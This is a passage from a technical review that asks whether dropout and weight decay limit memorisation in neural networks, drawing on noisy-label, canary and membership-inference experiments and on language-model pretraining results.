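Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, varied the strength. They trained a small AlexNet-style network on CIFAR-10 with real labels and a separate copy with random labels, and repeated this for each setting of six regularisers:

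| Regulariser | Range |
|---|---|
| Dropout | Rates from 0 to 0.9 |
| Dropout on the input pixels | Rates from 0 to 0.9 |
| Weight decay | Coefficients from 0 to 1 |
| Random noise on the input | Standard deviations from 0 to 5 |
| Random noise on the hidden units | Standard deviations from 0 to 0.3 |
| Dropout with adversarial training | Dropout rates from 0.03 to 0.5 |

(Adversarial training adds images with small changes designed to cause mistakes.)

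For each regulariser, Arpit and colleagues plotted the best validation accuracy on real labels against the final training accuracy on random ones. A flat curve means the regulariser can reduce the fit to noise without lowering validation accuracy on real labels. Dropout did best among the single regularisers, and dropout with adversarial training did best overall. They do not recommend a particular rate.

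Their claim is about the speed of memorisation. The learning rate halved every 15 epochs, so a network that memorised slowly could run out of useful training time before fitting every label. A low final accuracy on random labels therefore doesn't show that the network could never have fitted them.

The two papers are compatible. Zhang and colleagues showed that several networks can fit random labels under ordinary regularisation. Arpit and colleagues showed that much stronger dropout can slow the fitting of random labels in one small AlexNet, without harming a copy trained on real labels. The only network that weight decay kept from fitting random labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiments was also an AlexNet. However, neither comparison shows that dropout can separate wrong labels from right ones when both are in the same training set.

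Becker and Risse (2024), in *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric*, tested for memorisation in a network trained on real labels. They gave every CIFAR-100 image a second, random label with ten possible values. The main network learned only the true classes, while small added classifiers were trained to predict the random labels from its last layer of features. These classifiers eventually reached almost 100% accuracy. Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing (training towards slightly less confident answers) each lowered that accuracy.

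This measure probably overstates what the main network has stored. Each add-on receives 256 features and handles one class of 500 training images. A linear classifier of that size can fit arbitrary labels on about 500 points if their features are distinct enough, even if the main network has memorised nothing. The drop under regularisation may therefore mean only that images of the same class have become more alike in the last layer. Becker and Risse also warn that memorisation could move to earlier layers, where their method would miss it. When they trained the network directly to make the random labels unpredictable, the measure fell but test accuracy did not improve.

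### Which labels a network learns first

Arpit and colleagues also trained networks on partly random labels. Validation accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted the noise, which suggests that they learned the general pattern first. According to *ChronoSelect* (2025), this finding became the basis of many methods for training on noisy data. These methods treat examples whose loss stays small as probably correctly labelled.

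Networks can also learn wrong labels faster than right ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on arithmetic data that included wrong answers, and in the first epochs the networks learned these faster than the right answers. Each training step used the entire training set. The paper's proposed explanation is that a wrong label can produce a larger gradient than a right one. A three-layer network trained on MNIST showed the same order. Early stopping is therefore not a dependable substitute for a regulariser, even when the only concern is wrong labels.

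### Wrong answers in modular arithmetic

In *To Grok or not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) used a task with an exact rule, addition modulo 97. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 96 and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 97. For 50 and 60, the sum is 110, so the answer is 13.

There are 9,409 possible pairs. In the main example, a network with one layer of 500 hidden units trained on half of them, and 35% of those training pairs, about 1,600, had a random answer. The results depended on the weight decay coefficient λ:

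| λ | Accuracy on the training answers, wrong ones included | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| 5 | Between 70% and 90% | Near 100% |
| 15 | About 65% | Near 100% |
| 20 | Chance | Chance |

With no weight decay, the network learned the rule and memorised the exceptions. At λ = 15, training accuracy fell to the share of training labels that were correct, because the network gave the true sum even for the corrupted pairs, whose right answers it had never seen. At λ = 20, it learned the rule and then lost it as its weights shrank towards zero.

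These settings are extreme compared with the usual 0.1 for language models. At λ = 15 and the learning rate of 0.01 that Doshi and colleagues used, PyTorch's AdamW would shrink every weight by 15% per step.

The network also passed through a stage in which it had memorised the wrong answers. Modular addition is a standard example of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and only much later, suddenly, gets new examples right. With regularisation, Doshi and colleagues observed a second transition after this sudden improvement. Training accuracy dropped from 100% to the share of correct labels as the network stopped reproducing the wrong ones. Stopping training as soon as test accuracy was high could have left all the wrong answers memorised.

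The circuit-efficiency account of grokking (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why weight decay favours the rule. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, whereas a rule needs weights of about the same size however many examples it covers. With enough data, the rule can fit the training set with smaller weights than memorisation can, so weight decay moves the network towards the rule. The arithmetic results agree with this, since networks tolerated more corrupted labels when they had more training pairs.

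### Why the rule survives dropout

In the same network, dropout also shifted units from memorising exceptions to computing the rule, because the rule has many interchangeable parts.

A unit that helps compute the rule has weights that rise and fall like a wave across the numbers 0 to 96. If its frequency is *f*, its response to the pair (*m*, *n*) is the square of a sum of two cosines, with angles *a* = 2π*fm*/97 and *b* = 2π*fn*/97. The square contains the term

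$$2\cos a\cos b = \cos(a+b) + \cos(a-b)$$

and cos(*a* + *b*) depends only on *m* + *n*. The unit's outgoing weights are another wave of the same frequency, so its contribution to the score of answer *q* includes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi f\,(m+n-q)}{97}\right)$$

If *q* is the correct answer, this term is at its maximum for every frequency, so the contributions add up. For any other *q*, the waves cancel. The remaining terms have random phases and mostly cancel when there are many units.

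The rule needs 49 frequencies, and the network has 500 units, so about ten units can share each frequency. If dropout removes half the units at random, about five per frequency are left. The chance of losing all ten units for a given frequency is one in 1,024. Backing up 1,600 unrelated exceptions in the same way would take far more units, because each exception would need its own backups.

Doshi and colleagues told the two kinds of unit apart by checking how closely each unit's weights resembled a single wave. They removed units one at a time from the network trained without regularisation. When they removed the least wave-like units first, the network reproduced fewer of the wrong answers in its training data, while its accuracy on new sums stayed high. Removing the most wave-like units first had the opposite effect.

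Traces of the wrong answers remained even under strong weight decay. For corrupted training pairs, the network's scores peaked at both the true sum and the wrong answer. At λ = 15 the peak at the wrong answer was much lower, so the network no longer gave that answer. But when Doshi and colleagues removed the wave-like units from this network, accuracy on the wrong answers rose slightly towards the end, and at λ = 5 it clearly rose. Weight decay had only partly erased the wrong answers, and the rule overrode what remained of them. A measure that compares the wrong answer's score with those of other incorrect answers, as exposure does, might still have detected them.

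Dropout worked less well in other networks:

- In a two-layer network with ReLU units, the most common type, even moderate dropout prevented both learning the rule and memorising the exceptions.
- In small transformers, rates above 0.1 did not help, and only weight decay made the network correct all the wrong answers.
- On MNIST with wrong labels, weight decay again led a four-layer network to ignore them, while more dropout lowered both training and test accuracy.

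The results also depended on the loss function. Most of these experiments used squared error. With cross-entropy, weight decay worked only in a narrow range of values, and dropout worked only at very high rates.

### One wrong label in ten

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training photographs an incorrect label and trained a ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, for 50 epochs. With standard dropout at a setting of 0.4, the network fitted 100% of the correct labels and 99.5% of the wrong ones, even though the correctly labelled images contradicted the wrong labels.

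Standard dropout changes its mask at every step, so over 50 epochs an image's wrong label can influence every unit in the network. Maini and colleagues instead used example-tied dropout. In the version they compared with standard dropout, 40% of the units in each layer are always active. Each training image also has a fixed selection of other units, which are active only when the network trains on that image. After training, the developer switches off all the image-specific units.

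The shared units receive consistent updates from thousands of images, so they learn the general pattern. An image's own units are always available when that image appears and are rarely used for others, so the network can easily store the image's peculiarities in them.

Maini and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and on MNIST. The last column gives the share of wrong labels that a network would match by chance if it had not been trained on them. This share is one ninth of the test error, because each wrong label was chosen at random from the nine incorrect classes.

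| Dataset | Wrong labels reproduced, all units on | Image-specific units off | Expected by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| SVHN | 99.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| MNIST | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

By this measure the method removed nearly all the memorised labels. With the units switched off, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 79.3% to 82.7%, but accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%. Most of the images the network now got wrong were ambiguous, mislabelled in the original dataset, or so unusual that it had to memorise them.

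Sharing more units helps the network classify unusual images correctly, but it also makes the network reproduce more of the wrong labels. With 10% of the units shared and 10% assigned to each image, the final network got 84.2% of the correctly labelled training images right and reproduced 2.9% of the wrong labels. With 60% shared, the figures were 93.0% and 4.9%.

### The general pattern beneath the wrong labels

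A network that reproduces wrong labels can still contain much information about the true classes. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, trained several types of image network with between 0% and 100% of the labels randomised. They classified new images using the activity of one layer at a time. One of their methods finds a typical direction of activity for each class and assigns a new image to the class whose direction is closest. This method uses the same corrupted labels, but if most of the images labelled "dog" are dogs, the typical direction still mostly reflects dogs.

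Test accuracy usually peaked early and then fell as the networks fitted the wrong labels. Accuracy from the best single layers fell much less, so the networks had kept more of the general pattern than their final answers showed. Ketha and Ramaswamy call this latent generalisation. They could recover some of it without further training by replacing the final layer's weights with these typical directions. This worked in most cases, with ResNet-18 the main exception.

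They also ran preliminary experiments with dropout at a rate of 0.2, placing it after every fully connected layer in the plain convolutional networks and only before the last layer in ResNet-18. Latent generalisation developed in much the same way with and without dropout. With dropout, one of their two main methods gave different early results in the later layers of networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but the other did not.

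The position of the dropout may also have mattered. Maini and colleagues reset one layer of their ResNet-9 at a time and retrained it using only correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce those labels. Dropout applied only before the last layer would probably not remove what earlier layers have stored.

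### When a regulariser can overturn a stored label

The least-squares model from the discussion of rare facts also applies to a mislabelled example. Let +1 stand for "dog" and −1 for "cat", and suppose one photograph of a dog is labelled "cat". The features it shares with thousands of correctly labelled dogs give a prediction of +1. To reproduce the wrong label, the model needs a correction of −2 from features that only this photograph has.

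If regularisation leaves a share *s* of that correction, the prediction is 1 − 2*s*. The model answers "dog" as soon as *s* falls below one half. For an example with *m* features of its own, the earlier formulas for *s* give these thresholds:

| Features of its own | Weight decay needed | Dropout rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *n*λ above 1 | Above 50% |
| 10 | *n*λ above 10 | Above 91% |
| 100 | *n*λ above 100 | Above 99% |

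The calculation assumes that regularisation leaves the shared pattern intact. This is plausible for weight decay when thousands of examples support the pattern, but much less plausible for a dropout rate of 91% or more. That may be why standard dropout failed on CIFAR-10, and why weight decay corrected wrong answers in more of the arithmetic networks than dropout did. It also suggests that a dropout rate of 20% is unlikely to overturn a wrong label.

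When no general pattern contradicts the label, the prediction starts at 0 and the label is −1. The model then predicts −*s*, so it still answers "cat" however small *s* becomes. Regularisation can only weaken this preference or slow down training, as dropout did for Arpit and colleagues. Fully random labels on real photographs are a less extreme case, because similar photographs with different labels interfere with each other. Zhang and colleagues found that networks began to converge sooner on images of random noise than on real photographs with random labels, and suggested that the noise images were easier to tell apart.

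A regulariser can also remove contradicted labels without losing accuracy only if the rule covers the correct data. In the model, weight decay that overturns the label of a mislabelled cat also overturns the correct label of an exception, such as a dog that looks like a cat. Modular addition has no correct exceptions, so a regulariser could remove the wrong answers without losing accuracy on new sums. Photographs do include correct exceptions, so under the long-tail argument a network should lose accuracy when it stops fitting them.

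Dropout and weight decay are therefore most likely to reduce memorisation when the memorised items contradict a simple rule that fits the rest of the data. They are less likely to prevent memorisation of a phone number or password, because it contradicts no such rule.

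## Tests on inserted secrets and on membership inference

The most direct way to test whether a regulariser protects a secret is to insert one into the training data, train with and without the regulariser, and measure how well the model has memorised it. Carlini and colleagues did this with a nine-digit number and found no measurable benefit from dropout or weight decay. By contrast, membership inference tests on classifiers show that both regularisers can make training examples much harder to detect, but mostly at strengths that reduce accuracy somewhat, and mild weight decay has sometimes helped the attacker.

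### Canaries under weight decay, dropout and quantisation

Carlini and colleagues inserted one canary into the financial news used to train their small character model. They first added weight decay while training on the full 5 MB. Validation loss did not improve and memorisation did not fall. The model does not overtrain on that much text even without weight decay, so there was little for it to correct.

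The next experiment used the 5% sample, on which the model does overtrain. Weight decay lowered the validation loss, as it usually does, but did not change the canary's exposure.

Dropout made no difference on the full dataset either. On the 5% sample, Carlini and colleagues tried rates from 0% to 90% and trained ten models at each rate to average out chance differences. Test accuracy was about the same at rates up to 20% and fell above 30%. They found no statistically significant reduction in memorisation.

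In their last test, they quantised the model by rounding every trained weight to one of 256 values. The canary still ranked first and they could still extract it, so its memorisation evidently did not depend on the fine detail of the weights.

Weight decay on the 5% sample is the most informative of these tests, because it reduced overtraining without changing how much the model memorised the secret. The dropout result is weaker evidence, because a difference that is not significant with ten models per rate could still be a modest reduction. The paper gives no exposures or error ranges for the regularised models. It also omits the strength of the weight decay, so a stronger setting might have reduced memorisation.

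Exposure depends on rank, so it could miss a drop in a canary's probability if the canary stayed in first place, although Carlini and colleagues' curve-fitting estimate reduces this problem. Exposure did respond to other changes in training, falling to a few bits under differentially private training and varying with minibatch size. In models with 200 units per layer, average exposure was 9.0 with 16 examples per batch and 32.5 with 128, although the models reached nearly identical training and test losses. The test would probably have detected an effect of that size from dropout.

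The tests covered one small recurrent network (a type that reads text one token at a time) and one canary format. Carlini and colleagues report that the choice of format makes little difference. They also found that other networks with about 620,000 weights memorised the canary, with exposures of 35 to 38 in recurrent networks and 18 to 24 in convolutional ones. They did not repeat the regulariser tests on these networks.

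*Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (2022) ran a similar experiment on images. It placed a small patch of distinctive pixels in a single training image, to imitate a case where software meant to remove private details misses one. Image classifiers could memorise the patch before they overfitted. Dropout, data augmentation and batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs within each minibatch, did not remove the risk, and memorisation was more likely when they were used. *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks* (2022) also found that regularisers failed to reduce memorisation. A patch that occurs once and identifies its image perfectly is a rare, informative feature, the kind that dropout penalises least in Wager and colleagues' analysis.

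### Regularised classifiers and simple attacks

*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), which introduced the attack, also tested the L2 penalty as a defence. The classifier became more accurate, but the attack still worked. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) cites later work in which a large enough penalty made attacks no better than guessing, but warns that a penalty that large may lower accuracy too much.

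In *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş (2020) measured this trade-off for eight regularisers. They trained small convolutional networks on three image collections and attacked each network in two ways. The loss attack flags an image as training data if the network's loss on it is below the average training loss. The learned attack trains a second classifier to tell from the network's output probabilities whether an image was in the training data.

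The table gives results for CIFAR-10, calculated from the reported baselines and percentage changes. Each setting is the one that best resisted the loss attack while losing no more than 5% of the original accuracy. Advantage is Yeom and colleagues' measure, on which random guessing scores zero.

| Regulariser | Accuracy on new images | Advantage, loss attack | Advantage, learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
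| Almost none | 81.9% | 35.8% | 18.5% |
| Dropout, rate 0.5 | 79.1% | 25.7% | 15.4% |
| Spatial dropout, rate 0.25 | 81.4% | 14.5% | 11.8% |
| Weight decay, 0.0005 | 82.7% | 29.7% | 25.1% |
| Early stopping, epoch 20 of 30 | 79.1% | 26.7% | 14.6% |
| Random cropping | 78.9% | 2.6% | 5.0% |

Ordinary dropout helped only a little. Spatial dropout, which removes whole groups of related units, helped more, with almost no downside, probably because neighbouring units in a convolutional network carry similar information and can substitute for each other. Weight decay made the network more accurate and slightly more resistant to the loss attack, but it raised the learned attack's advantage by more than a third. On CIFAR-100, the same strength of weight decay raised that advantage by about 27%, and accuracy fell slightly.

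Much stronger weight decay, at 0.1, cut the two advantages to 6.7% and 1.4%, but accuracy fell from 81.9% to about 71%. A developer who cares only about accuracy would not choose that setting. When Kaya and colleagues picked the most accurate setting of each regulariser, the loss attack's advantage fell by an average of only 22% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

Kaya and colleagues also checked whether training images remained distinguishable when the attacks failed. For each image on which a network was not already confident, they measured how much they had to alter it to make the network confident of the correct label. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, heavy random cropping made the loss attack no better than guessing, but training images needed about 5% less change than new images. They warn that a failed attack can give "a false sense of privacy", because a better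 attack might use the remaining difference.

### Detection with few false alarms

An attack's average advantage is a poor guide to whether it can identify anyone with confidence. Recent studies therefore measure the share of training examples an attack detects while wrongly flagging only one in 1,000 other examples. Random guessing at that false-positive rate would detect 0.1% of the training examples.

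The usual membership-inference attack is LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack. The attacker trains many imitation models, half of them with a given image and half without. The attacker then takes the probability *p* that each model assigns to the image's correct label and converts it to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). These values roughly follow one bell curve for models that trained on the image and another for models that did not. The attacker computes the same value for the target model and flags the image as training data if the value fits the first curve much better. Images with well-separated curves have high counterfactual memorisation.

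Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, varied dropout and weight decay separately in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10:

| Dropout rate | Weight decay | Test accuracy | Training images detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 | 92.6% | 4.77% |
| 0 | 0.0005 | 93.8% | 5.93% |
| 0 | 0.005 | 92.2% | 1.39% |
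| 0 | 0.01 | 89.3% | 0.54% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 18.9% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 0.0005 | 92.8% | 3.21% |
| 25% | 0.0005 | 92.2% | 2.24% |
| 50% | 0.0005 | 90.0% | 1.01% |

This comparison is the best evidence that the two regularisers reduce memorisation of individual examples. A dropout rate of 10% nearly halved detection and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Raising weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.005 cut detection by three quarters and lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points. But the most accurate network in the table was also the easiest to attack. Raising weight decay from 0.00005 to 0.0005 increased both accuracy and detection. Mild weight decay also helped the learned attack in Kaya and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results. The comparison includes no measure of spread, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

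Jebreel and colleagues also tested both regularisers together on Purchase-100, a collection of shopping records, without data augmentation. Raising dropout from zero to 50% and weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.001 reduced detection from 4.49% to 0.83% and test accuracy from 94.9% to 93.2%.

Dropout reduced detection here but had no clear effect on the canary. One likely reason is that LiRA depends on how confident a model is. A regulariser that makes the model less confident on its training images brings the two curves closer together, even if the model still labels the images correctly. The canary test depends only on whether the inserted number ranks above other numbers. The data also differ, since most photographs share features with others in their class and a random number does not.

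### Data augmentation, early stopping and a white-box attack

Data augmentation often protects training images with less loss of accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, Jebreel and colleagues replaced Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, with rotation, colour changes and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another. Detection fell from 5.93% to 1.87%, while accuracy stayed at 93.7%. In *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026) started with a network trained without augmentation, and LiRA detected 19.56% of its training images. When they combined all their augmentation methods, detection dropped to 0.18% and test accuracy rose from 76.6% to 89.2%. *Membership-Doctor* (2022) found augmentation more effective than the other defences it compared, even when the attacker also used altered copies of the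 images.

Augmentation helps because the network rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice. It is hard to apply to a phone number, because changing a digit produces a different number.

Rahmani and colleagues also attacked one network at six points during training, which shows the limits of early stopping. Four of the six are enough to show the pattern:

| Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training images detected |
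|---|---|---|
| 75.9% | 67.4% | 0.10% |
| 86.0% | 68.3% | 0.16% |
| 93.6% | 72.3% | 4.6% |
| 100% | 76.8% | 18.28% |

Stopping training early enough almost eliminated detection but lowered test accuracy by more than eight percentage points. The last checkpoint was both the most accurate and the most exposed to detection, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have kept it.

Weight decay had little effect on an attack that reads the weights themselves. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *ImpMIA*, start from a theoretical result that training tends to produce weights close to a weighted sum of gradients from the training examples. Their attack computes a gradient for every candidate image and searches for the coefficients that best rebuild the network's weights. Images with large coefficients are probably members. On CIFAR-10, they compared networks trained with no weight decay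 and with the common setting of 0.0001:

| Weight decay | AUC | Detected at 0.01% false positives | Detected with no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 2.93% | 1.62% |
| 0.0001 | 0.81 | 2.76% | 1.41% |

With 25,000 training images, the drop from 2.93% to 2.76% is about 40 images. Golbari and colleagues note that the drop is consistent with regularisation suppressing memorisation, but a difference this small could easily be noise. The regularisation setting is also weak, at a fiftieth of the value that cut detection by three quarters in Jebreel and colleagues' network.

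### Average success and the most exposed examples

A regulariser can lower an attack's average success while leaving the most exposed people almost as easy to identify. Suppose an attack gives each example a score, and that scores for non-members follow a normal distribution. Of the training examples, 99% are ordinary and score 1 standard deviation higher on average. The other 1% are unusual and score 10 higher. A regulariser then cuts the ordinary examples' lead to 0.2 and halves the lead of the unusual ones, which the network has stored across many more features. With the same spread of scores in every group, the results are:

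| | Without the regulariser | With it |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| All members detected at 0.1% false positives | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Unusual members detected at 0.1% false positives | 100% | 97% |

Measured by AUC, the attack is now little better than guessing, because AUC averages over everyone and nearly all members are ordinary. The stricter detection rate has also more than halved. But almost all of the improvement is among ordinary examples, and people with unusual records are barely better protected than before.

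An attack with a higher AUC can detect fewer members at a low false-positive rate. Against Jebreel and colleagues' baseline CIFAR-10 networks, a simple confidence cut-off had an AUC of 0.60 but detected 0.097% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, no better than chance. A version of LiRA that needs less computation and uses only imitation models that did not train on the image had a lower AUC, 0.56, but detected 3.3% of members at the same false-positive rate.

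Their regularised networks showed a different pattern from the invented example. On Purchase-100, detection fell by a factor of five while AUC fell only from 0.70 to 0.63, so regularisation must have protected many of the easily detected examples as well. The attacker could also be less certain that a flagged example was a member. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, dropout and stronger weight decay, about a third of the images flagged at the strictest setting would be false alarms if only 1% of the candidate images were members.

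Some training images nevertheless stayed exposed. Jebreel and colleagues repeated the regularised CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, training 256 models each time. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA flagged 18,132 of the 50,000 images in at least one repetition and 2,748 in all 12. An image could be flagged in a repetition even if it was detectable in only some of that repetition's models, but chance alone would almost never flag the same image in all 12. A single repetition would not have reliably identified these images, since the sets flagged in any two repetitions shared only about half their combined entries.

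### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, often private dataset. The model usually goes over this data several times, which makes memorisation more likely. Few researchers have varied dropout or weight decay in fine-tuned language models and measured the effect on memorisation.

*LoRA-Leak* (2025) is the clearest test of both dropout and weight decay. It fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on news articles, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains only a small number of added ones. Each dataset had 8,000 to 10,000 examples, and training ran for three epochs. Several of the attacks compared the fine-tuned model with the original, which is public, so an attacker would not need to train a separate reference model.

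At strengths from 0.0001 to 0.1, weight decay changed the best attack's AUC by no more than 0.01. On the news articles, for example, the AUC was 0.765 without weight decay and between 0.763 and 0.766 with it. The generalisation gap hardly changed either, so the experiment does not show that weight decay reduces overfitting while leaving memorisation in place.

The short training run probably explains this. *LoRA-Leak* used AdamW, which shrinks a weight by only about 1% in 1,000 steps at a typical learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1. Fine-tuning runs are often too short for such a small effect to matter, whereas pretraining can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

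Dropout had a clearer effect, but only at extreme rates. At 95%, the best attack's AUC fell by as much as 0.154, on the news articles, while the model's performance remained fairly stable. At 99%, the best attack's AUC on the chatbot conversations fell to 0.543, but the model became noticeably worse. These rates would ruin most networks, but they were tolerable here because dropout affected only the added weights, and the model still relied mainly on its frozen original weights.

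*LoRA-Leak* reports only AUC for these defences, which doesn't show whether dropout protected the most exposed examples. Each test used 512 non-members, so a single false alarm gives a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Measuring detection at the lower false-positive rates used for image classifiers would require a much larger sample.

Early stopping can come too late to prevent memorisation in fine-tuning, as in the canary experiment. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned language models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs. After each epoch, they gave the model 12 to 20 tokens from a training example and checked whether it reproduced the next 20 exactly. Memorisation rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before validation loss reached its minimum.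 Stopping at that minimum left more memorised text than stopping at the best task score.

A stopping rule based on memorisation worked better. Slack and Al Moubayed tracked how many runs of four to six tokens the model copied, a number that tended to rise before the model reproduced whole passages. They ended training when the average passed a threshold. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, this cut the share of examples reproduced word for word from 21.8% to 9.8%, but lowered task performance by about 8 points.

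Slack and Al Moubayed also write that weight decay and dropout "have proven inadequate in fully reducing memorisation" in large language models, citing *Memorization Without Overfitting* by Tirumala and colleagues. Tirumala and colleagues trained their models with both regularisers set to zero, so their paper can't support the claim. Slack and Al Moubayed did not vary either regulariser themselves, and *LoRA-Leak* did not measure word-for-word extraction, so neither paper shows whether ordinary dropout or weight decay would stop a fine-tuned language model from reproducing a private passage.

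## Dropout, weight decay and forgetting in language-model pretraining

Weight decay barely affected membership inference in *LoRA-Leak*'s short fine-tuning runs, but it has far more time to act during pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. There, it makes models forget inserted text faster, although most of the evidence comes from benchmark questions that each appeared many times. It seems to have much less effect on passages that a model has memorised from only a few copies. Developers have mostly stopped using dropout in pretraining.

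### One pass over the data, with little or no dropout

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trace the decline of dropout. Its inventors used a rate of 0.5, BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used 0.1, and the developers of recent open models such as LLaMA do not report using it. Most models now train on each passage about once, which makes overfitting unlikely. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) suggested a dropout rate of zero for the first pass, and higher rates only if the data have to be repeated.

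Liu and colleagues tested whether dropout still helps. They trained BERT, which learns to fill in masked words, on 10 billion tokens. They also trained two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on a deduplicated version of the Pile. The dropout rates were 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and some runs used dropout only for the first 35% of training. Models without any dropout had the lowest loss on held-out text. They also did better on grammar and question answering, and marginally better on a test of logical inference.

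One result of the experiment is relevant to removing stored facts, although the experiment did not measure memorisation. Liu and colleagues tried to overwrite facts in the BERT models with two editing methods. One method succeeded more often in models trained without dropout, while the other worked equally well in models trained with and without it. They suggest that dropout leads a network to keep several independent copies of a fact. If so, dropout could make a stored secret harder to delete, but the evidence is weak because only one of the two methods showed a difference.

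Weight decay is still standard, usually with a coefficient of 0.1. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) traces this value to the GPT-3 recipe of 2020. According to Han and colleagues, weight decay's main role in single-pass training is now to keep optimisation stable and help it converge, rather than to improve generalisation.

The default weight decay coefficient of 0.1 is not always the best value. When Han and colleagues trained models on 20 tokens per parameter, coefficients between 0.5 and 1.0 gave the lowest validation loss. At 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 gave a lower validation loss than 0.3 or 1.0, although the model trained with 0.3 did better after fine-tuning. A developer who plans a long run and tunes only for validation loss may therefore have no reason to exceed the default, even if stronger decay would reduce memorisation.

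### Stronger decay when the data repeat

Good text is scarce relative to computing power, so some developers train on the same text several times, and overfitting returns. Kim and colleagues limited their models to 200 million tokens of web text. With decay at 0.1, too many passes made validation loss rise, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned the decay, the learning rate and the number of passes together for each size of model:

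| Parameters | Best number of passes | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

The highest values are about 30 times the default. With these settings, larger models did better than smaller ones again.

Other groups report the same pattern. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues trained a 257-million-parameter model repeatedly on 100 million tokens, and tuned weight decay lowered its validation loss from 3.88 to 3.42. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a 30-million-parameter model needed a decay of up to 1.6 when the data repeated many times. The effect also appears in much larger models. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), doubling the default decay of 0.0316 raised the benchmark score of 12.6-billion-parameter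 models from 0.489 to 0.523 for ten passes over the data, but lowered it slightly, from 0.550 to 0.547, for a single pass.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put a number on the benefit. They took a standard formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data, and added a penalty for repetition:

$$\text{penalty} = P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

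Here *N* is the number of parameters, *U* the number of distinct tokens, *R* the number of passes after the first, and *P* a constant fitted to many training runs. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut *P* by about 70%. By this formula, a model with the stronger decay can make about three times as many extra passes before it has the same penalty.

These results concern performance on new data, so they do not establish how strongly the model memorises a secret in the repeated text. Each pass over the text strengthens the model's memory of the secret, while the stronger weight decay weakens it. Validation loss does not indicate which effect is larger.

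Dropout might be useful again in this setting. Kim and colleagues expected it to help but did not test it. Xu and colleagues tested a relative of dropout that hides random input tokens in an extra copy of each training sequence. It lowered validation loss by 0.006 to 0.03 beyond what strong weight decay achieved alone. They use a simplified mathematical model to argue that hiding tokens discourages a network from relying on details peculiar to one passage, but their evidence for this is again an improvement in loss.

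The effect of weight decay also overlaps with that of settings developers choose for other reasons, such as batch size. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on a billion tokens and varied the batch size. With 512 sequences per batch, the best validation loss was 3.124, and tuning the weight decay was important. With 64 sequences, the best loss was 2.977, and the weight decay that worked best for one pass was still best after 20. Min argues that the noisier gradients from small batches already act as a regulariser. Small batches also mean more steps per pass, so at a given learning rate and decay coefficient, the weights shrink more between repeats of an example.

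*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found that language models with a billion parameters reproduced less training text word for word when they trained with smaller batches. Batch size made the most difference for sequences that occurred more than 32 times. In the canary experiments of Carlini and colleagues, exposure was also lower with smaller batches.

### How weight decay dilutes an old update

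The formula for AdamW shows how much of an early training step remains in the finished model. Write *u*ₜ for the rescaled gradient at step *t*, and let the learning rate ηₜ vary over the run. After two steps, the weights are

$$w_2 = (1-\eta_2\lambda)(1-\eta_1\lambda)\,w_0 - (1-\eta_2\lambda)\,\eta_1 u_1 - \eta_2 u_2$$

The second step has shrunk the first update along with everything else. Continuing in this way to the last step, *T*, gives

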